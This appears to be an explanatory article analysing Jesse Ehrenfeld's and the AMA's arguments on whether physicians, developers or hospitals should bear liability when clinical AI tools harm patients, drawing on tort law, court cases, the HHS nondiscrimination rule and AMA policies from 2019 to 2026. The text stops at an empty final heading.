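# Jesse Ehrenfeld on physician liability for harms from clinical AI tools

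## Who is liable today when a clinical AI tool harms a patient?

Jesse Ehrenfeld, president of the American Medical Association (AMA) from June 2023 to June 2024, argues that liability for harm from clinical AI should rest with whoever can best reduce the risk, and should not fall on the physician by default. In his view, that is often the tool's developer or deployer. A clinical AI tool is software that uses AI to inform or make decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, such as a program that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram or one that warns of early sepsis. The developer is the company that designs, trains and maintains the tool. The deployer is the hospital, health system or practice that buys or licenses it and uses it.

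US law has no general regime for injuries from clinical AI tools. An injured patient has to rely on ordinary tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, and much of which varies from state to state. The patient can sue the physician, the hospital or the developer, and often sues more than one. Whether Ehrenfeld is right about who is liable by default depends on how likely each of those claims is to succeed.

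### Suing the physician

Malpractice is negligence by a health professional, and a patient who alleges it must prove four elements: the physician owed the patient a duty of care, the physician breached it by falling below the standard of care, the patient suffered an injury, and the breach caused it. Duty is seldom in doubt once a physician has taken on a patient, and most disputes are about breach and causation.

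The standard of care is the care that competent professionals would give in similar circumstances. Courts traditionally measured it by custom, meaning what reasonable practitioners in the specialty actually do. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, compares that test with a newer one from the 2024 Restatement, an influential summary of tort law that courts consult but need not follow. Under the newer test, customary practice can itself fall short, so a physician cannot escape liability by showing that colleagues were equally careless. On this view, if everyone in a radiology department accepted the tool's readings unchecked, that would not make the practice competent.

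A faulty tool seldom excuses the physician, because the standard of care applies to the physician's decision, whatever prompted it. Suppose a tool recommends an unusually high dose, the physician prescribes it, and the patient is harmed. The physician is probably liable if competent colleagues would not have prescribed that dose. Now suppose the high dose was right for this patient, but the physician ignored the tool and gave the usual one. Even if the patient does badly, the physician is probably safe from liability because the usual dose was standard care. Physicians therefore have a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes part of its value.

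Following a particular AI tool may become part of the standard of care once competent physicians in a specialty routinely do so. Mock-jury experiments suggest that lay people already tolerate physicians following AI tools fairly well. But courts move slowly, and they take the standard largely from expert witnesses.

In Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024), Neel Guha, who studies law and computer science and works with Mello, explained that patients who sue over a physician's use of software usually allege that the physician should have caught the error or reached the right conclusion independently. That is a lot to ask because, as Mello pointed out in the same interview, hospitals adopt many of these tools to help overworked staff, and a generative tool saves no time if someone carefully reviews everything it produces. People come to trust the tool or stop caring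 enough to check it, which researchers call automation bias.

Still, these cases are hard for patients to win. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, note that the patient must show that the physician was unreasonable to follow or reject the output, which is hard when nobody can see how the model produced it. Models also work better for some groups of patients than for others, and the physician may have had no way of knowing that the output was unreliable for that patient.

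### Suing the hospital

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. Many hospital physicians in the United States are independent contractors, though, and for them the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. Vicarious liability gives the patient a defendant with more money, but in both cases the patient must first prove that the employee or contractor was negligent.

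A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Courts already expect hospitals to check the competence of the physicians they admit to their staff, and a patient could argue that a hospital owes similar care in choosing and monitoring an AI tool. How far such a duty would extend is unsettled. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that the treating physician had selected, but it left open a claim that the hospital had negligently failed to investigate the implant. The judges worried that a duty to investigate would be expensive and add little to safety if hospitals merely repeated the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. That worry applies less to AI tools that the FDA never reviewed, although few hospitals are well equipped to test an opaque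 model themselves.

Mello thinks hospitals are doing too little. Mello told Stanford Law School that many have no process for vetting and monitoring these tools, so they cannot reasonably expect physicians to bear the remaining risk. Mello still expected physicians to be "at the pointy end of the stick".

### Suing the developer

Under product liability law, the makers and sellers of a defective product are liable for the injuries it causes. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item, or the warnings and instructions. In theory, this suits AI fairly well. If a model learned almost entirely from the records of one ethnic group and fails on another, the defect seems to be in its design or warnings, and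 a physician at the bedside could hardly have fixed it.

To bring a product liability claim, the patient must first persuade a court that the software is a product. Courts have traditionally reserved that term for physical things, and have tended to see decision-support software as closer to a service because the physician can reject its advice. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha describe, the court dismissed design-defect claims because algorithms are not products and liability might implicate free-speech rights. But courts have already treated autonomous driving software as a product, Mello told Stanford's Scope blog. Plaintiffs increasingly want the same treatment for AI health tools, especially those embedded in devices, according to a law firm's overview, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. A patient can also sue the developer for ordinary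 negligence, which does not depend on the software being a product, but must then show that the developer was careless and that it owed patients a duty even though a physician made the final decision.

The patient must also prove that the software was defective, which means showing how and why the error occurred and, in most states, identifying a reasonable, safer design. Causation is hard to prove too, for example when a tool makes physicians more accurate overall, a case Mello raises. A patient whom that tool failed must argue that the injury would not otherwise have happened, yet a physician working without it might have been more likely to miss the same disease. Mello points out in Stanford HAI's *Who’s at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that, as a result, a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that lawyers can understand.

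A developer accused of failing to warn may also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts developed it for prescription drugs, requiring the manufacturer to warn the prescribing physician rather than the patient, because the physician can weigh the risks for that individual. Applied to AI, the doctrine allows a developer that gave adequate warnings to argue that the physician who received them is responsible. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on generative AI and misdiagnosis, argues that the doctrine fits poorly because the developer is better able than a busy clinician to detect when a language model's fluent answer rests on invented evidence. That argument is persuasive for errors hidden in plausible text, but less so for a tool whose developer has published clear limits and error rates, which a physician can read much like a drug label.

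Preemption, the rule by which federal regulation of a product can bar some lawsuits under state law, has a limited effect on clinical AI because it depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a catheter that had received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a pacemaker that reached the market through the lighter 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Almost all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, and by 2024 only three had premarket approval. It was still unsettled then whether preemption covers devices that take the De Novo route, a separate route for novel products of low or moderate risk. Preemption does not protect the many clinical AI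 tools that never go to the FDA.

Developers also often license their tools under contracts that disclaim liability. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT, as Mello described them to Stanford's Scope blog, ruled out using it for medical decisions and disclaimed liability for any injury. Courts have historically not enforced product makers' disclaimers in personal injury cases, but this helps the patient only if the software counts as a product. The contract has more effect between developer and hospital. An indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, can make one party pay for a case the other lost.

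Mello and Guha recommend clauses under which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Hospitals have the leverage to ask for these clauses because developers are competing for their business and data. In 2024 Mello saw little sign that hospitals were using this leverage, and objected that developers were "reshaping the liability landscape just through contract". The AMA's October 2026 liability framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

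### What courts have decided

Few court decisions show how these rules apply to AI. The main survey is Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024). According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Examining the Liability Risk Surrounding Artificial Intelligence Tools in the Healthcare Environment* (2024), they collected judicial opinions in tort cases about AI and other software, inside and outside health care, and supplemented them with news, legal newsletters, scholarly articles and jury verdicts. They found 803 distinct cases and analysed the 51 in which courts had dealt with software errors that led to physical injury.

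Those 51 include both medical and non-medical cases, and Mello and Guha's policy brief on the study doesn't count the health care cases separately. Hardly any involve modern AI, so the analysis relies on cases about conventional software to predict how courts will treat AI. The abstract calls the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

Some of the medical cases concern software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner* the court upheld a claim that a confusing drug-management interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Others concern software inside devices such as infusion pumps and surgical robots. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error reprogramming a pump. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of such devices often failed because they pointed to the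 malfunction but could not name a specific flaw. Courts also drew no clear distinction between AI and older software, so a ruling about a simple program may apply to a very different kind of system.

The remaining medical cases, in which a clinician consulted software before deciding on care, bear most directly on Ehrenfeld's claim. The Alabama Supreme Court decided one of them, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, in May 2023 (the full opinion is on Justia). Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart evaluation after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic had licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. One of the clinic's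 physicians had personally read his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal too. A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson, and less than three weeks later he died of an arrhythmia caused by a congenital heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two physicians who owned it, and the trial court entered judgment for all of them without a trial. In Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, a report for Axios, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That is only part of what happened. The Alabama Supreme Court did rely on the licence when it held that interpreting scans and diagnosing heart disease were the physicians' job. But it had other reasons for rejecting the negligence claim against HeartWise:

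- Alicia Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, the two kinds of mistake that the court placed within the company's responsibility, and had no evidence of either.
- The complaint did not allege negligent design. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built to screen people in their fifties.
- The alleged negligence concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, and she conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

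HeartWise also remained in the case. The court revived a fraud claim against it after finding substantial evidence that Joshua Sampson relied on the company's website in choosing the clinic. It also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its physicians, but on the procedural ground that they had never asked the trial court for judgment on it. The court did not decide whether the physicians should have questioned the software's report.

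So the licence helped the developer but did not make it immune. Under the court's reasoning, a patient facing the same licence might still succeed by showing that the software's protocols were wrong. The case is an even weaker precedent for AI, because the opinion describes software that compared measurements with protocols from a University of Minnesota screening centre and does not discuss machine learning.

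More recent accounts differ. HLC finds little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability for AI tools, and no clear framework for claims against developers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts increasingly hold companies answerable for the behaviour of the AI they design, train and deploy. He was describing AI in general, and "deploy" could cover a hospital as easily as a software company. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that in most states health care providers remain the liable party when something goes wrong with a patient while they are using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

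### What "by default" means

Liability falls on the physician by default because a malpractice claim is easier to bring than the alternatives, though no statute requires this result. Malpractice claims are well established, and a treating physician clearly owes the patient a duty of care. To hold the developer liable, the patient may have to establish that software is a product, identify a specific flaw in a model that its own makers struggle to explain, and overcome the argument that the physician made the final decision. A vicarious claim against the hospital requires negligence by someone caring for the patient. Hospitals rely on human review to make AI safe, but Mello told Stanford HAI that tools that keep a person in the loop may be more likely to create liability for hospitals and clinicians, because the error may be connected to how the person and the tool interacted.

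Liability can extend beyond the physician. Anderson named the health system as the party responsible at present, and where a physician is an employee, the hospital may well share or bear the cost. Often nobody pays. Mello observes that few negligent injuries become claims, and there is little evidence so far of claims involving software. A physician who uses a clinical AI tool is therefore not automatically liable for its mistakes, but is usually the easiest individual to sue over them, including mistakes the physician had no practical way to detect.

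## What does Jesse Ehrenfeld argue, and what was he responding to?

Ehrenfeld is a practising anesthesiologist and a professor at the Medical College of Wisconsin. He is also a clinical informaticist, a physician who specialises in medical data and software. Morse reports in *AMA*, a Healthcare Finance News article, that he joined the American Medical Association's Board of Trustees in 2014 and chaired it from 2019 to 2020. In Lubell's *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?*, written when Ehrenfeld was the association's president-elect, he says he sees chances every day to use AI tools to improve the care he gives.

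### What he has said

That article also includes an early remark by Ehrenfeld on liability, made at a forum on device regulation. He said regulators should oversee AI firmly without overburdening developers and should consider how to "limit liability in appropriate ways for physicians", but he did not say who should bear the liability instead.

He did say so later in 2023, as president. In the AMA podcast episode *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*, the host asked who would be liable when generative AI made a mistake. Ehrenfeld answered that physicians and the health care industry were likely to be "on the hook", much more than the developer. He said a then-current federal proposal would hold physicians "solely liable" for harm from an algorithm they relied on. He said the AMA's view was that liability belonged with "the people who are best positioned to mitigate the harm".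 He expected that to be the developer, the implementer or the buyer, and "often not the end user, the clinician".

Ehrenfeld's fullest statement is in an interview with the trade magazine TechNation from the second half of 2023. He named the developer, the software vendor, the implementer, and whoever bought or licensed the technology, and said it was "misguided" to place all the liability on the end user. He made the same case in a news interview that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine reprinted as *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls*, and called the federal proposal a "market killer".

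In December 2023, Ehrenfeld gave the closing keynote at a forum on AI in health care run by HIMSS, a health technology association. The AMA had just published its principles for AI, which cover liability, according to Healthcare IT News' *AI liabilities and regulations concern physicians*, a short notice of an interview at the forum. By March 2024 he sounded more urgent. "We're seeing lawsuits already," he told a meeting on physicians' lobbying priorities, according to Politico's *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?*. The article doesn't identify the lawsuits.

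Later in 2024, after Ehrenfeld's presidency had ended, Robeznieks reported on his remarks at a Stanford symposium in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*. Ehrenfeld had warned that AI in medicine could "go horribly off the rails" without the right conditions on regulation, liability and ethics. Robeznieks also quotes a social media post in which Ehrenfeld gave the AMA's position that accountability should rest with "those in the best position to know the potential ..." and to mitigate the harm, such as developers or those who require physicians to use a tool. Ehrenfeld wrote that physicians should not be liable when information about a tool's quality or safety is "unknown or withheld". In the 2023 interviews, he had tied accountability only to the ability to reduce risk, but in the post he also tied it to knowledge of the risk.

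### Liability should follow the ability to reduce risk

Ehrenfeld has made this case in interviews, a sentence or two at a time. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Liability for a harm should rest with whoever is best placed to reduce the risk of it.
2. A physician who uses a clinical AI tool often cannot inspect it, change it or find out how well it works.
3. The developer, the vendor, or the organisation that bought or installed the tool often can do at least some of these things.
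4. So liability should often rest with one of them and not with the physician.

Ehrenfeld states the opening principle without defending it. The principle resembles an idea from the economics of law that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

Ehrenfeld told TechNation that physicians receive "very little information" about how a tool was trained or how it uses patients' records. Physicians want to know whether a tool is effective and safe, what its limits are and how its makers dealt with bias. Developers have to disclose very little about tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, and physicians increasingly find such tools already built into their electronic health records. For example, a physician who sees a sepsis risk score in a patient's record may not have chosen the model and cannot retrain it, though the developer can.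 The hospital can at least check the scores against its own patients' outcomes or switch the tool off.

Ehrenfeld lists the other parties who might be liable, joined by "or", but gives no rule for dividing liability among them. This is a gap because they control different risks. A developer chooses the training data, while a hospital decides which patients the tool is used on and who sees its alerts.

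On Ehrenfeld's principle, a physician should remain liable when the physician is best placed to prevent the harm, so he is not asking for immunity. He gives no examples, but an obvious one would be a physician who uses a tool on a child after reading that it works only for adults. A physician can also be the deployer, as the two clinic owners in *Sampson* were, and Ehrenfeld's principle would not have removed them from the case. He seems aware of this, since he told TechNation only that the buyer "often will not be the physician".

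His argument conflicts somewhat with his view of what AI is for. In the AMA podcast he called these tools "a copilot but not an autopilot" and said that they cannot replace a clinician's judgement. If physicians must always exercise their own judgement, it is natural to hold them responsible for the result. Politico noted that the AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" because physicians must never rely entirely on AI, and that this position helps the technology companies that want physicians to be responsible for the final decision. Some of those companies compare diagnostic software to GPS, where the driver has to stay on the road whatever the directions.

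The two views can be reconciled, because physicians can catch some errors by using their judgement but not others. A physician can notice that a recommended drug is on the patient's list of allergies, but, seeing one patient at a time, has almost no chance of noticing that a model misses a disease more often in one ethnic group. Ehrenfeld's principle would treat these errors differently, but he hasn't said how a court should distinguish them.

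### Liability will slow adoption

Ehrenfeld also argues that if physicians are liable whenever they rely on a tool's output, they will hesitate to rely on it, and a tool that nobody can rely on is hard to justify buying. "It'll kill the market," he said on the podcast. This argument would apply even where the physician was best placed to prevent the harm.

Ehrenfeld's argument is also meant to appeal to developers. He acknowledged to TechNation that a manufacturer might be glad to see liability placed solely on the end user, but said many companies and trade associations shared his fear that this would keep buyers away. In a December 2022 comment on the federal proposal, the MPL Association (2022), which represents malpractice insurers, had similarly warned that the proposal would deter the use of all clinical algorithms, including those that help the patients it was meant to protect.

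These are predictions from interested parties, and Ehrenfeld offered little evidence for his. When TechNation asked whether unsettled policy was holding physicians back from adopting AI, he said it was "too early to tell". On the podcast he said about 20% of US practices already used AI, mostly for administrative work such as scheduling. Fear of liability could explain why so few used it for clinical decisions. But he also said in that episode that even the most advanced tools could not yet diagnose and treat disease, which would explain the low clinical use just as well.

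### The federal proposal

Ehrenfeld did not name the proposal in these 2023 interviews. The article that AAPM reprinted says he was "likely" referring to an update of federal anti-discrimination rules. That is almost certainly right, because he later wrote a column objecting to the final version of that update.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In August 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces it, published a proposed update, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, with a new provision on clinical algorithms. The term covered everything from paper flowcharts to complex computer models. The provision would prohibit "covered entities", including hospitals, physicians and insurers that receive federal funds, from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national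 origin, sex, age or disability by using such algorithms in their decisions.

One of HHS's examples was an equation for estimating kidney function that adjusted the result for race. It made Black patients' kidneys appear 16 percent healthier than white patients', which reduced the number of Black people referred to specialists or placed on transplant lists. A hospital that relied on the equation could be discriminating against Black patients even if it had no part in writing the equation.

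Ehrenfeld's claim that the proposal would make physicians "solely liable" for harm from an algorithm they relied on does not accurately describe the text. The provision covered discrimination, not medical error in general. A physician who followed a tool's advice and gave the wrong dose would not have violated it unless the mistake was also discriminatory. It applied to hospitals and insurers as well as physicians, and it would not have prevented an injured patient from trying to sue the developer under ordinary tort law. A complaint of discrimination would not have led automatically to a penalty. HHS said it would examine what the covered entity had done to prevent discrimination, and would try to secure voluntary compliance.

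He did have a point, though. HHS wrote in its preamble, the explanation published with the proposed text, that covered entities were not liable for algorithms they hadn't developed, but could be liable for decisions made in reliance on them. This distinction does little to protect a physician whose decision was discriminatory because the algorithm was. HHS added that a covered entity remained responsible even if it did not know how the tool worked. The provision placed no duty on outside developers, so under this rule only the users of a tool could be held to account.

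HHS accepted Ehrenfeld's premise that individual providers were unlikely to have designed the algorithms they used, but still concluded that whoever makes the decision is accountable for it. It suggested that covered entities write policies on using algorithms, monitor the effects and train their staff. A large hospital can do all of this, so Ehrenfeld's principle would support holding the hospital responsible as the deployer. His objection is much stronger for a physician who works in a small practice or whose employer chose the tool.

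HHS could also cite the AMA for support. In the preamble, HHS recommends an AMA framework for AI as "helpful guidance" and reports the AMA's advice that providers should not use a tool they don't adequately understand. A physician who followed that advice would avoid some of the risk Ehrenfeld described, but would have to give up many of the tools he wants physicians to use.

### The final rule

HHS published the final rule in May 2024. It replaced the term "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools", confirmed that these include AI, and kept the ban on discrimination. It also specified that covered entities must make "reasonable efforts" both to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

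HHS added these duties in response to comments like Ehrenfeld's. Commenters had objected that they could not audit every algorithm and might be liable for bias they knew nothing about. One wanted to limit physicians' liability to cases where a reasonable physician knew, or should have known, that a tool was likely to discriminate. The MPL Association asked for a narrower rule that covered only biases the user actually knew of. HHS did not adopt either limit as such. It said that users need not obtain a developer's training data or identify every tool that indirectly measures race or another protected trait, but that a user with reason to suspect a problem should consult public sources or ask the developer.

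HHS addressed developers in a separate rule, which its office for health information technology issued in January 2024. The rule requires companies that sell certified health record software to disclose information about the decision tools they supply with it. Ehrenfeld had backed the disclosure plan in his TechNation interview. The rule gives physicians some of the information he said they lacked, but it doesn't cover tools from companies outside the certification scheme.

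In his 2024 column *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, Ehrenfeld called the final rule "significantly more permissive" than the proposal. He still found it concerning because it placed new duties on physicians and exposed them to penalties if they relied on tools that caused discriminatory harm. This description is much more accurate than "solely liable". HHS would dispute only part of it, because in its view the law already banned discrimination and the rule explained how that ban applied to these tools. However, the duties to identify risky tools and reduce the risk do go beyond a ban on discrimination.

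Also in 2024, Robeznieks reported that the Federation of State Medical Boards had issued principles declaring physicians liable for harm caused by algorithm-enabled tools. As Robeznieks describes them, the principles are closer than the HHS rule to what Ehrenfeld had feared, because they cover more than discrimination. But the federation is not a federal agency, so its principles are not federal law.

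Covered entities had to comply with the new duties by May 2025. At the time, the American College of Radiology (ACR) was unsure how far HHS would enforce them, because the department had removed online guidance and was reorganising. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced on June 1, 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rest, so the provision on decision support tools remains in force. HHS never adopted the 2022 wording, so nobody can say whether it would have killed the market.

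### His move to Aidoc

In January 2026 Ehrenfeld became chief medical officer of Aidoc, a company that sells AI for reading medical scans. Stempniak reports in *Radiology vendor Aidoc hires former AMA president as chief medical officer* that Aidoc holds more FDA clearances for computer-aided detection than any other company, and that hospitals use its products to care for more than 60 million patients a year. Axios reported that Aidoc was seeking FDA breakthrough approval for a tool to triage several abdominal conditions.

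Aidoc is a developer, so it could face more liability if courts or legislators adopted Ehrenfeld's principle. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA called in November 2026 for laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. Such laws could also add to Aidoc's costs. The AMA's call came more than two years after Ehrenfeld's presidency and is not evidence of what he thinks now.

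Ehrenfeld does not appear to have spoken publicly about liability since he joined the company. His statement on joining was about radiologists and the promise of new models. In a 2026 interview summarised by Oxeon, he said that clinical AI carries a very different risk from administrative AI, and that hospitals' main problem is getting clinicians to use the tools they have bought.

As AMA president, Ehrenfeld spoke for physicians, who would gain if liability moved to developers. He now works for a company that could lose from that change. Both jobs are reasons to check his factual claims carefully, but neither affects the merits of the argument he made in 2023.

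## What do the AMA's liability provisions say?

Ehrenfeld told interviewers in 2023 that liability should fall on whoever could best reduce the harm, repeating a position the AMA had held since 2019. The AMA has added to that position several times, mostly after his presidency.

The House of Delegates sets the AMA's formal policy, often by voting on reports from the Board of Trustees. The AMA also issues principles and briefs without a vote of the delegates. All of these texts determine what the AMA lobbies for, but they are not law, and courts are free to ignore them.

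### The 2019 policy

The AMA's first AI policy, from 2018, committed it only to exploring the legal questions about liability. Policy H-480.939 followed from a Board report in 2019, and the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) quotes its main provisions. Its general principle is that liability and incentives should be "aligned" so that whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks, and to avert or reduce the harm, does so. Strictly, this is a principle about prevention, in which liability gives the party that can fix a problem a reason to fix it.

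A firmer clause covers autonomous AI, meaning tools that reach a clinical result without a physician reviewing each case, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina. The AMA says developers of these tools "must accept this liability" when the system fails or misdiagnoses, both through measures such as carrying medical liability insurance and in their contracts with users. A developer that was fully insured but disclaimed all liability in its licence would not meet this clause.

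Under another clause, whoever mandates the use of an AI system must bear "all applicable liability" if the mandate "prevents mitigation of risk and harm". The 2024 document presents this as existing policy. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, Becker's Hospital Review's report on the delegates' meeting that produced the 2019 policy, already mentions liability for "mandatory uses". The AMA is worried about employed physicians, who may have no choice if their hospital requires a tool or buys a records system with AI built in. But the clause is narrower than that concern, because if a hospital requires a tool and lets physicians override it freely, the mandate has arguably not prevented anyone from reducing the risk.

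The AMA also objects to gag clauses, which forbid users to disclose a system's flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. It wants payers to refuse to cover systems subject to these clauses, and whoever initiates or enforces one to assume liability for any harm. This follows from the general principle, because a company that hides a fault stops everyone else from guarding against it.

### The 2023 principles and the 2024 policy

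In November 2023, during Ehrenfeld's presidency, the Board of Trustees approved advocacy principles that the AMA's Council on Legislation had drafted. In the announcement, which ITNonline reprinted, the AMA promised to keep working to ensure that physicians' liability for using AI "is limited and adheres to current legal approaches". That commitment covers only physicians, so a legislature could honour it without making any developer or hospital liable.

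The trustees took a report based on these principles to the House of Delegates in June 2024, the month Ehrenfeld's term ended. Delegates debated AI intensely, could not agree, and postponed the decision until November, according to MDedge. The report covered liability, but the objections the trustees answered in their revised version were about disclosure. Some commenters feared that telling physicians and patients about every use of an algorithm would overburden hospitals.

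The revised policy became full AMA policy when the House of Delegates adopted it on November 12, 2024, five months after Ehrenfeld left office. Its liability section restates the provisions on mandates, autonomous AI and gag clauses, and adds that physicians who "do not know or have reason to know" of concerns about a tool's quality and safety should not be liable for its performance. Ehrenfeld made much the same point in his social media post about information that is "unknown or withheld." This protection also resembles the limit that one commenter unsuccessfully urged HHS to adopt in the Section 1557 rule.

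This protection has two limits. "Reason to know" means that a physician cannot keep the protection by avoiding information. If the developer warns in the instructions that the tool is unreliable in children, a paediatrician who never opened them still had reason to know. The protection also covers only the technology's performance. If a tool labels a chest X-ray normal and the radiologist, without looking properly, misses a tumour that any colleague would have seen, the clause does not excuse the radiologist's careless reading.

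The policy is less clear about developers. In the liability section, only developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. In a later section on misinformation, the AMA applies nearly identical words to "developers of AI systems" in general and cites its 2019 policy as authority, although the 2019 clause covers only autonomous systems. The difference matters because the AMA also says that, with few exceptions, a human able to override the AI should be involved in medical decisions. If the narrower wording governs, the AMA's firmest demand on developers applies mainly to tools it wants to be rare. Ordinary tools that advise a physician would be covered only by the general principle, which doesn't name the developer.

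Ehrenfeld's own statements were broader than the autonomous AI clause. In his TechNation interview he did not confine developers' liability to autonomous tools.

The AMA also wrote a brief for state legislators and medical societies that reviews state activity in 2024. Physician liability is one of its three main subjects, along with transparency and health plans' use of AI.

### What the AMA concedes

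The delegates adopted the recommendations at the end of the 2024 report as policy. In the preceding explanation, the AMA is more cautious about the physician's position. It acknowledges that physicians are "ultimately responsible for the appropriate selection and use" of devices and other products in their practice. A physician could face a claim for choosing a tool that nobody had clinically validated, or for using a tool on patients it was not intended for. The AMA also expects AI to become part of the standard of care in particular specialties, and says physicians who fail to use it might face claims.

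The AMA warns that physicians who plead that they did not know or understand the system will probably weaken their defence, and that relying on a tool whose developer has disclosed little is likely to increase their risk of liability. Yet the policy in the same document would protect physicians on the grounds that they did not know of a problem.

The two positions are compatible, since the warning is a prediction of what courts will do and the policy is what the AMA would like them to do. Fewer cases fall under both than it seems, because a physician who made no effort to understand a tool would often have had reason to know of its faults. A conflict does arise when a physician asks sensible questions and the developer won't answer. The AMA thinks such a physician should not be liable for the tool's errors, but it advises thinking carefully before using the tool at all.

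The AMA wants developers to disclose a tool's limitations, the data behind it, the evidence that it works and how they maintain it. It describes this transparency as a way to help shield physicians from liability, because disclosure makes it easier to trace an error to its source. But disclosing a limitation also gives physicians reason to know about it, so a long list of disclosed weaknesses could leave them worse off under the AMA's own test.

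### The 2026 texts

In June 2026 the House of Delegates adopted further policies on AI, which the AMA summarised as treating AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. They add little on liability. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the AMA will seek legislation that subjects AI tools to appropriate regulation, including on liability, and requires that physicians direct their use. A hospital that forced a tool on its staff would violate that requirement, but a physician who did direct the tool's use would be easier to blame for the result.

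The October framework addresses liability much more specifically. The AMA released it as an issue brief on October 29, 2026, so it states the AMA's position but is not a resolution of the delegates. The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the AMA's recent guidance to organisations on governing clinical AI.

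The framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. This is close to Ehrenfeld's 2023 argument but goes further by assigning duties to each party, where he only listed who might be liable.

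The framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce reports. Such clauses can undo any division of liability that a court or legislature makes. In its 2019 policy, the AMA had addressed the same problem by asking developers of autonomous AI to accept liability in their contracts.

Two weeks later, in November 2026, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking new legislation. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Finally, it wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when they require the use of a specific AI product and it makes a harmful error.

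One of the AMA's reasons is that a physician may be unable to check what went into a recommendation. An AI system might suggest a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician would see only the suggestion.

The November policy is wider than the earlier texts. Its insurance demand covers AI companies generally, not just the developers of autonomous AI covered by the 2019 clause. Bettelheim says it also makes an organisation that requires a tool responsible for the tool's errors, whether or not the requirement prevented anyone from reducing the risk. This addresses the employed physician's complaint much more closely than the 2019 wording did.

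### Dividing liability and shielding physicians

The AMA often asks both for liability to be divided according to control and for physicians to be shielded from it. Dividing liability this way moves a claim from one defendant to another, so the patient still has someone to sue. Shielding physicians, however, removes a defendant, and the rest of the law determines whether the patient can sue someone else instead.

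The 2019 policy and the October 2026 framework mainly divide liability. The November 2023 liability commitment only limits what physicians owe. The November 2024 and November 2026 policies do both, and in each the limit could apply where the division would not. Under the 2024 policy, for example, a patient might lose a claim against a physician who had no reason to suspect the tool, and then lose against the developer too, because current law makes it so hard to prove a specific defect in software.

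Compulsory insurance would not solve this by itself, because a liability policy pays only if the patient can establish that the insured company is liable. According to Bettelheim, the AMA argues that responsibility should pass to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems that require a tool. To achieve that, legislators would have to make claims against physicians harder to win and claims against those companies easier to win.

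### A hypothetical case

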